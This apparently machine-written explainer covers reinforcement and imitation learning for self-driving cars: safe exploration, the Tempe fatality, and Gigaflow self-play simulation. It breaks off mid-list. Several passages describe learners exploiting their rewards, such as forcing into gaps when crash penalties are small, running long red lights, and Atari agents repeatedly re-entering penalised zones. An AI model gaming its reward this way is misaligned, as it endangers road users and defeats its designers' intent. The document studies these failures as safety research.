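# Trial-and-error learning in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems, and the use of simulation to contain it

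## What is trial-and-error learning, and where does it enter a self-driving car?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Developers of self-driving cars use it to teach a car to make decisions in traffic, such as when to pull out, how hard to brake, and whether to let another driver in. The program makes mistakes as it learns, and on a public road those mistakes can kill people who never agreed to take part. Developers therefore do nearly all of this training in simulators, computer models of roads and traffic where a crash damages nothing. The safety of the resulting car depends a good deal on how closely the simulator matches the world, and on what evidence developers and regulators demand before the car carries passengers.

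### Learning to merge

Suppose a car on an on-ramp has to join a stream of motorway traffic. At every step, the program has a description of the car's situation, called the *state*. For example, *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) describes the state using the merging car's position, projected sideways onto the main road, and the two vehicles ahead of that point and the two behind it. The program then picks an *action*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) allows its car five actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down, move one lane left, or move one lane right.

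The learning system receives a *reward*, a single number, after each action. In the 2024 merging study, the reward is higher when the car is midway between the vehicles in front and behind, falls with jerk (sudden changes of acceleration, which passengers feel as a lurch), and includes a bonus of 1 for completing the trip. The chip maker NVIDIA suggests a cruder starting reward in a guide to its driving-simulation software: +1 for progress along the route, −10 for any collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small deduction for straying from the path a human driver took.

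The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A good merge can require a sacrifice early on, such as braking now to reach a better gap in five seconds, so training cannot simply chase the next reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*,

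r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) usually lies slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose the car decides once a second, γ is 0.95, and the reward is 1 for a completed merge and −10 for a crash. Forcing a way into the first gap takes three seconds and ends in a crash one time in twenty, so the expected return is 0.95³ × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), or about 0.39. Waiting for a wider gap takes ten seconds and ends in a crash one time in two hundred, which gives 0.95¹⁰ × (0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 10), or about 0.57. Training will therefore favour waiting. If an engineer cuts the crash penalty from 10 to 2, the returns become 0.73 for forcing a way in and 0.59 for waiting, and training will favour forcing a way in, even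 though the algorithm works correctly in both cases.

The example took the crash rates as known. A real learner starts without them and has to estimate the value of each action by trying it. Yan and colleagues use a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the method nudges that estimate towards

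r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state s′. Over many repetitions, information about a crash travels backwards from the moment of impact to the decision, several seconds earlier, that made the crash likely.

A program learns nothing directly about an action it never tries, so trial-and-error learning includes *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally. In a car, some of those random actions will cause crashes. Yan and colleagues call such exploration "fundamentally at odds with the safety-critical nature" of self-driving cars. The problem is worse because training takes millions of interactions, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation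 of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

### Copying human drivers, and how small errors grow

Imitation learning avoids the crashes that come with learning by trial and error. Developers record people driving and train the policy to reproduce what the person did at each moment. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats every moment as a separate exercise with a known right answer. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing behaviour cloning but acknowledges that it is still the dominant way to train driving networks.

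The trouble starts when the trained car drives itself. If it steers slightly too far left, it is soon a few centimetres off the centre of the lane, where the careful drivers in the recordings seldom were. The policy has few examples to go on there, so its next output is likely to be a little worse. The recordings also contain few recoveries, because good drivers seldom need to recover. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a minor deviation can eventually carry a car off the drivable road.

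*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes. If the policy errs with probability ε in situations like those in the recordings, and the drive lasts T steps, the chance that it makes its first mistake at any given step is about ε. After that, it may be in an unfamiliar situation and err at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T × ε × T, or T²ε, whereas independent mistakes would add up to only Tε. For a car that decides ten times a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions in familiar situations, a one-minute drive is 600 steps, so the bound is 36 mistakes, compared with 0.06 if mistakes were independent.

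Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the half-trained policy drive. An expert then gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, these answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. If the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, errors grow in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested this on two video games, one of them a kart-racing game. On a real road, DAgger would bring back the original problem, because a half-trained policy would have to drive the car while the data was collected.

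The T² figure is a worst case, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that behaviour cloning often works well in practice, most easily when the network is capable of matching the expert exactly. But the error can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, as steering and braking do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some control problems of this kind, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled naturally damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time did better in its simulations. The paper also finds that plain behaviour cloning is enough if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations.

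Engineers at Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had met the problem years before. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that with pure imitation it still got stuck behind, or hit, a car parked on a narrow street. They also describe a failure at stop signs. In the recordings, a car near a stop sign is usually slowing down already, so a network that receives its own recent motion as an input can learn to brake only when it is already braking, and would never start braking when driving alone. Bansal and colleagues hid the motion history in half of the training examples. They also shifted recorded paths by up to half a metre, so that the network would practise returning to its lane, and penalised predicted collisions. The improved network drove a real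 car, but they thought that highly interactive manoeuvres, such as merging, might still need reinforcement learning.

### Open loop and closed loop

Behaviour cloning is *open-loop* training because the policy's output has no effect on the next example it receives. Driving is *closed-loop* because each action changes what the car encounters next. Reinforcement learning is closed-loop by nature, and so is DAgger, even though it doesn't use rewards.

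Engineers also use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to describe testing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation, which replays recorded traffic, to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars move but do not react to the test car. If the test car brakes, the recorded car behind may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulator, the car behind brakes too. The most realistic place to close the loop is a real road, but *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) rules this out as unsafe. This danger is the main reason the field relies so heavily on simulation.

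### Inside a self-driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules running from sensors to wheels. On the on-ramp, *perception* turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, including the position and speed of a truck alongside. *Prediction* forecasts where the truck will be over the next several seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, for example to merge behind the truck, and *control* converts that plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can inspect and repair each module separately, but nobody can write rules for every odd situation in traffic.

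An *end-to-end* system replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration, or a path for the car to follow. Developers train the whole network together, so training can adjust even the earliest layers of image processing to reduce errors in the final driving. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as using the same approach. Waymo objects that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision, and that such systems did not meet its safety bar. Axios notes that Waymo also has a long head start to protect, and Waymo's own system is something of a hybrid. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals run through the whole model, but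 the model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

As of 2026, developers mostly use reinforcement learning to train or refine planning, and they usually apply it late in the training process. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step process. Imitation first produces a policy that drives like a competent person in ordinary traffic. Reinforcement learning then trains that policy on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, that barely appear in recordings of human driving. In an end-to-end system, the second step can adjust the whole network, but this takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to generate camera images as well as the positions of cars.

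Waymo's version has what the company calls an inner loop, in which its driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. An outer loop takes examples of poor driving from real trips, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the result in simulation. Waymo releases the new version to its cars only after a safety review. The company therefore uses experience from the road in later training, but the weights in a car carrying passengers remain the ones it approved. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, trains its planner by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in the simulation. It too has a separate safety layer that screens each plan before the truck acts.

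*World Engine* (2026) provides the best evidence for the two-step process on a production-scale system. It trained a planner by imitation on more than 80,000 hours of driving, then applied reinforcement learning to simulated variations of hazardous scenes from real logs. The collision rate fell by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated test scenarios, a large gain over a strong starting point. The road test that followed needed no human takeovers, but it covered only 200 kilometres, which many commuters drive in a week, and that is too short to confirm the gain on real roads.

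In an early exception to this, Kendall and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane using a single camera. The 2026 survey of mixed traffic credits them with the first successful use of the method in a real car. Alex Kendall co-founded Wayve, and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the company's first demonstration as a system that learned to drive in a day, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. Following a lane on a short stretch of road is much easier to learn by trial and error than merging, because no other driver has to react.

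### Some road terms, and two senses of "sandbox"

A *safety driver* is a trained person in a test vehicle who can take over at any moment. When Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it put its safety drivers in the passenger seat.

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, including watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes for an entire trip, but it is not an ADS because the person behind the wheel has to monitor it throughout and remains responsible. Every ADS has an *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. An ADS that merges well on a ramp in dry daylight may not be designed to merge there in snow. Waymo's ODD in Austin began as a mapped zone with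 fixed boundaries, which the company widened as results came in.

In engineering, a *sandbox* is a confined setting in which mistakes cannot harm outsiders. One example is a simulator, where even the car is virtual. Another is a closed test track, where the car, the tyres and the wet tarmac are real, but the pedestrian is a dummy and the other drivers are staff who know what to expect. A track captures physics that a simulator may get wrong, but nobody can stage millions of merges on it.

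A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement that permits limited trials under a regulator's supervision, often with exemptions from rules that would otherwise forbid them. The trials may take place on public roads, among people who have no part in them. The limits apply to what the company may do, such as how many vehicles it runs and where. They don't make a collision less harmful, so a car that explored at random could still run someone over.

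## Why can't a car learn by trial and error on public roads?

A permit can confine a learning car to a few streets, but the car still has to explore there, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain and sometimes irreversible. Those results can harm pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part, and a program that starts out knowing nothing about driving makes far more errors than any city would accept. The objection depends on all of these conditions together. A robot arm in a locked cage may explore freely because it can't hurt anyone, and a racing driver may risk his life on a closed track because he chose to.

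### Actions with unknown results

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an influential early description of this problem, which it calls "safe exploration". The paper contrasts exploring in a video game, where the worst result is a lost score, with exploring in the world, where a bad choice can fly a robot helicopter into the ground. Common exploration methods offer no protection, because they either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. The paper adds that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long stretch, could do more harm than scattered random actions. In driving, a random turn of the wheel lasting a tenth of a second may have no effect, but a car learning by trial and error has to drive into a gap in oncoming traffic to find out whether it is wide enough.

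According to the paper, a little prior knowledge is often enough to show which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers can build this kind of knowledge into a system, such as by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is not true of a city street.

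*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for learning programs, set the stricter goal that a program should respect safety constraints during its initial learning as well as in normal operation. A car on public roads should meet this stricter goal because hitting a pedestrian does as much harm during training as after release.

### Results that nobody can undo

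Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes *ergodicity*, roughly that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored a reasonable amount. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, apply the point to cars, since a car cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. In their example, "Heaven or Hell", a learner must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell them apart without trying one. No learning rule can therefore guarantee a good result. Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor, who provides outside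 knowledge.

Averages can hide this kind of loss. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so a learner that compares average points per trip will choose the direct route. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep earning.

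Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They consider learners that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. Unless near-perfect reward is available forever, every possible event therefore either happens or moves permanently out of the learner's reach. If the event is the learner's own destruction, then with probability 1 the learner is either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem concerns an endless run by a learner that rules out nothing in advance, so it can't be used to estimate how often a real car would crash. It does count against the hope that a better exploration rule could remove the danger without outside knowledge.

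### People who did not agree to take part

When the delivery robot is destroyed, its owner bears most of the loss, but when a car crashes on a public road, much of the harm falls on strangers. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, treat road testing as an experiment on the public and judge it by the Belmont Report, a standard American statement of research ethics. The report's principle of respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A company can get consent from passengers before they get in, but not from everyone the car will pass.

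Medicine has a partial solution to this problem. Researchers who study emergency treatment cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, so an ethics board may approve the study after consulting the community, on condition that the researchers publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by public authorities can play a similar role for road tests, provided companies share enough data for the authorities to know what they are approving. They also consider it unfair that the public bears the risk while the companies gain most of the knowledge. They conclude that companies should share data, but not that road tests should stop.

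That argument concerns cars whose makers intend every manoeuvre to be safe. Random exploration is harder to defend. An authority would have to approve actions chosen because their outcomes are unknown, even though the company could try many of them in a simulator first. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) holds that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. A pedestrian in front of an exploring car has little protection and has neither volunteered for the risk nor consented to it.

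Researchers who can ask for consent do so even when the danger is slight. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers signed consent forms before making 20 crossings around a self-driving vehicle. Its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace, and a person on board could abort the trial. The San Francisco residents quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) had no such choice, and several called themselves guinea pigs or lab rats. Such comments come from people with a grievance and do not measure opinion across the city, but consent rules exist to prevent that grievance.

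### How many crashes learning would take

A hypothetical case shows the scale. The figures are invented.

- A car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour.
- It picks 1% of its actions at random, which gives 360 random actions an hour.
- One random action in 10,000 causes a crash, so the car crashes 0.036 times an hour, or about once every 28 hours.
- A fleet of a hundred such cars crashes 3.6 times an hour, or about 86 times a day.

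Cutting the random share to 0.1% would lengthen the interval to 278 hours per car, but the learner would take ten times as long to gather the same experience. If it needs a fixed number of random actions, the total number of crashes would stay the same.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers that at first moved at random and crashed often. The drivers took about a billion decisions to become competent. If a car needed as many decisions on public roads, then at the rates in the hypothetical case it would take ten million random actions and crash a thousand times, not counting crashes that result from a wrong lesson.

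Even the trained drivers collided far more often than humans do. On average, 0.38% of the vehicles in a nine-second scene collided, which is roughly one collision per 40 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, or about 620 hours at 40 kilometres an hour. The gap is several hundredfold, though the comparison is rough because the simulator counts even the slightest contact as a collision.

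### Why a large crash penalty does not help

Raising the penalty for a crash from ten points to a million may reduce the number of repeat crashes, but it cannot prevent the first one. In Q-learning, the penalty changes the program's estimates only after a crash. Until then, a program with no other knowledge rates pulling out in front of a truck the same whatever the penalty is. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states the general rule that, without prior knowledge, a program with no model of its surroundings learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

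Saunders and colleagues also found that the repeats may never stop. They trained programs on three Atari video games and labeled certain outcomes catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. A person blocked these outcomes at first. In a comparison condition, the blocking then ended and only a penalty remained. In two of the games, the penalty was larger than anything the program could gain by causing a catastrophe, yet in all three the rate of catastrophes did not appear to fall to zero. In Pong, this happened because the program's network gradually lost what it had learned about the forbidden zone while the program avoided it, until the program went back in and was penalized again.

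These were 2017 algorithms, and newer ones may forget less. But Yan and colleagues, writing about motorway driving in 2026, still warn that penalties can allow violations, especially early in training. A program with a good model of physics can predict a crash without having one, but its developers first need to obtain that model.

### A person ready to take over, and the death in Tempe

Trained safety drivers reduce the risk of a collision by taking over from the car, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives two reasons why such oversight may not suit exploration: the program may try too many risky actions for a person to oversee, or act too fast for a person to judge what it does. The car in the hypothetical case, for example, takes a random action every ten seconds.

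The best-documented failure of this safeguard happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

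| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and no predicted path crosses the car's |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
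| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second hold to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. After the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only reduce the impact.

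Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

These decisions left the safety driver as the main protection. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight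 of its safety drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and about five months before the crash it had removed the second crew member from its cars.

Uber was testing a fixed system that behaved as designed, and the car was not trying out actions to see what would happen. The crash therefore doesn't show how often a learning car would hit someone, but it is an example of how human supervision can fail. The NTSB found that people are very poor at watching automation for faults and get worse as faults become rarer. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

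Early in training, a car learning by trial and error would probably make errors too often for its supervisor to catch them all. Later, the errors would probably be rare enough for the supervisor's attention to drift, but still frequent enough to cause deaths.

### Learner drivers and the cost of delay

Teenagers also learn to drive on public roads, but they start with years of knowledge about how objects move and what pedestrians do, and they do not need to hit a wall to learn to avoid one. They try to drive well from the first lesson instead of jerking the wheel at random to see what happens, and they need tens of hours of practice, not years. Saunders and colleagues note that a licensed driver supervises the learner, as in a test car. The public accepts some crashes by learners, which supports letting a car that can already drive improve under supervision but gives little support to letting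 one start from nothing.

A more serious objection is that delaying self-driving cars could also lead to deaths. In testimony to the US Senate after the Tempe investigation, the NTSB said that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and linked the large majority of those deaths to human error. If self-driving cars could prevent even a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean about 3,700 preventable deaths, far more than road testing has ever caused.

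That is a reason to hurry, but it isn't clear that learning on the road would be faster. Cornelisse and colleagues ran their billion simulated decisions in 24 hours on a single graphics chip, whereas one real car would need more than three years of non-stop driving. The objection would be much stronger if developers found a vital skill that a car could learn only by making dangerous mistakes on public roads.

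Simulators miss some of what happens on real roads. Goedicke and colleagues mention a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and say that no plausible simulation would have included her. Such encounters are a good reason to test competent cars on real streets, with safeguards, but a car does not have to act at random to meet them. Harm on the road can also delay testing. After the death in Tempe, Uber's tests did not resume until December, nine months later.

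## How does a simulator let a car make its mistakes harmlessly?

A crash in a driving simulator harms no one because it is only a calculation. The program checks whether two rectangles representing vehicles overlap, subtracts points from the drivers' rewards and continues. The simulator runs much faster than real time, so a learner can repeat the same mistake thousands of times in an afternoon and get through the enormous number of mistakes it makes before it drives well.

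In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in Gigaflow, a simulator from researchers at Apple. They used no recordings of human drivers. The policy learned through self-play, in which copies of it drive everything on the road.

### A world of boxes and lanes

Gigaflow's world is almost flat. Each lane is a strip of four-sided tiles a metre long, and each road user is a rectangle between 0.8 and 7 metres long, so the same program can represent a pedestrian, a cyclist or a van. Gigaflow detects collisions but does not model their physical effects, such as spinning or crumpling. Instead of camera images, each driver receives a list of numbers describing its own motion, the shape of the nearby road, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users.

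The simulator has eight maps with a total of 136 kilometres of road, which it stretches, shears and mirrors to make 128 variants. At the start of each episode, it places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each one a destination. Merges and near misses arise unscripted because many drivers try to use the same stretch of road.

Even a simple simulated world needs careful design, as Gigaflow's traffic lights show. Gigaflow discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of everything beyond the light by about 3%, and a one-minute wait reduces it by about 18%. A driver trained on long red lights might learn to run them and accept the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light to ten seconds or less, and found that the trained policy also waited at longer ones.

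### One network, many kinds of driver

Copies of a single neural network with about three million weights drive all the road users. Every 0.3 seconds, each copy chooses one of 12 actions, which combine a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. The network trains on every copy's experience, so a world with 150 road users produces 150 samples per step. Unlike recorded traffic, this traffic improves along with the learner.

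But identical drivers can develop habits that work only with each other. Gigaflow counters this by giving the drivers different rewards. Each driver earns 1 point for reaching a destination or a waypoint, and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and so on. The program sets most of the weights on these terms at random for each driver. The collision penalty, for instance, is a random number between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. In a collision at 54 km/h, the most cautious driver loses 4.5 points and the most reckless loses 1.5.

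A smaller crash penalty can make it worthwhile for a car to force its way into a gap, as in the earlier merging example, and here the designers use that effect on purpose. Some simulated drivers run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Each driver is given its own reward weights but not the others', so it has to be ready for all kinds of drivers. After training, engineers can get a careful driver from the same network by setting the reward weights to cautious values.

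The program also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and makes up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave these drivers' experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to imitate them.

### How the policy learns from its crashes

Q-learning, described earlier, estimates the value of each action. Gigaflow uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The policy assigns a probability to each of the 12 actions, and the driver draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is how PPO explores. Before training, the probabilities don't reflect which actions are better, so the cars wander out of their lanes and hit each other.

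Training alternates between driving and adjusting the policy. While the policy drives, a second network called the critic predicts the return from each situation. The *advantage*, A, of an action is the actual return minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.5 at a junction, but the car pulls out, another car hits it, and the return is −2. The advantage of pulling out is then −2.5. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

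A large adjustment is risky because the evidence comes from how the old policy drove, and the new policy will encounter different situations. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from any one batch of experience. Let ρ (rho) be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each sampled action, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

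where "clip" replaces any value of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Gigaflow sets ε to 0.2. If the old policy braked with a probability of 10% and braking turned out well, the formula rewards a higher probability up to 12% and nothing beyond that. If braking turned out badly, the reward for making it rarer stops at 8%. Taking the minimum means that the limit applies only to changes in the right direction. If an update has accidentally made a bad action more likely, the full incentive to reverse the change remains.

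Most driving is uninformative, because a car going straight along an empty road, for example, gets almost exactly the return that the critic predicted, so its advantage is close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard every sample whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the samples and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. They expected the filter to save time and were surprised that it also produced a better driver. In a shorter comparison run, the policy trained without the filter failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

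### How long the policy keeps failing

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on a single machine with eight GPUs. Every hour it simulates 4.4 billion transitions (single steps by one driver), which add up to 7.2 million kilometres, or 42 years of driving. The full run of a trillion transitions took less than ten days and cost less than $8,000, based on the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres.

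Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at several stages of training on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. The times in the table follow from the length of a step and the hourly rate.

| Transitions | Driving time | Machine time | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 year | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
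| 1 billion | 10 years | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 48 years | 1.1 hours | Some cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 95 years | 2.3 hours | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge, but not reliably |
| 100 billion | 950 years | 23 hours | All the cars get through without incident |

A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night on public roads would need almost a year to reach the stage where merging is still unreliable, and more than nine years to reach the last row. Mastering a harder test, in which three streams of traffic join without traffic lights, took the full trillion transitions.

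### How good the finished driver is

For the final endurance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each simulated world, removed the random disturbances to the controls, gave every driver cautious reward weights, and let it decide 15 times a second. The cars averaged about 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. This figure is not comparable with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because the simulated cars know exactly where their neighbours are and meet only careful copies of themselves. The result does show that self-play can produce simulated traffic in which cars drive for years between incidents.

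When crashes become this rare, faults in the simulator account for many of the remaining ones. The simulator counted some cars as having left the road when they crossed gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The researchers watched videos of the incidents, fixed the bugs and retrained the policy, and repeated this many times.

Three outside benchmarks are stronger evidence, because other people designed them and the policy had not trained on any of them.

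- CARLA, an open-source simulator, has hand-designed hazards along its routes. On its longest set of routes, the policy scored 92, and the best earlier driver scored 83 when the researchers ran it themselves.
- nuPlan is based on recordings of traffic in American cities and Singapore. The policy scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner.
- Waymax is based on Waymo's recordings. The policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

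In both nuPlan and Waymax, the recordings supply the layout and the starting positions, but a simple car-following formula controls the other cars, and some of them drive badly. The phrase "amidst human drivers" in the paper's abstract is therefore a generous description of these scenes. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers blamed it for only five. They attributed most of the rest to scenes that started with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping, or to other cars swerving into the policy's car. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of every case.

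The much smaller experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. It trained a network with only about 50,000 weights, using a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, the policy reached 99.8% of its goals, and 0.44% of vehicles collided. Leading imitation models in Waymo's contest for simulated traffic collide in 5–6% of scenes, though their task is to reproduce human behaviour rather than to reach a given point.

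### Speed against realism

Gigaflow is fast because it leaves out details such as realistic camera images, which require computing light, texture and shadow for every frame. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators that draw such images run at tens of frames a second. At 50 frames a second, Gigaflow's trillion transitions would take more than 600 years.

Even simulators made of boxes must trade off speed and detail. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PufferDrive, an open-source simulator from Cornelisse's group and others, ran 745,000 driver steps a second on one server GPU, but it had only vehicles. TerraZero, which Wu and colleagues built at the software company Applied Intuition, reached 1.3 million with pedestrians and traffic lights included, and 2.8 million on eight GPUs. Their table lists Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight GPUs, which matches its speed before filtering.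 With the filter, Gigaflow reached 1.2 million, so TerraZero's lead is smaller than the table implies.

A policy trained this way cannot drive a real car by itself, because it needs exact positions and speeds for everything nearby and a car's cameras provide only images. One option is to keep the classical chain of modules, where a separate perception system lists the objects and passes any errors on to the policy. Another is an end-to-end network, which has to learn from images. Photorealistic simulators and world models (neural networks that generate what the sensors would record next) can provide these images, but too slowly for training on this scale.

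### Passing the skill to a policy with cameras

Gigapixel, a simulator that Rowe and colleagues introduced in June 2026, extends PufferDrive to draw what each driver would see. As a compromise, it draws only simple shapes, with plain boxes for vehicles and pedestrians, thin strips for lane markings and small spheres for traffic lights. It runs at about 50,000 driver steps a second on one GPU, which is fast for a simulator that produces images. Trial and error would still take too much computation, because reinforcement learning needs billions of steps and a large image-processing network needs a lot of computation at each one.

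Their solution is to give the trial and error to a small network and then have it teach the large one.

1. *The teacher.* A network with 2.7 million weights learns by self-play, much as in Gigaflow, from exact lists of positions and speeds. It trains for 25 billion steps.
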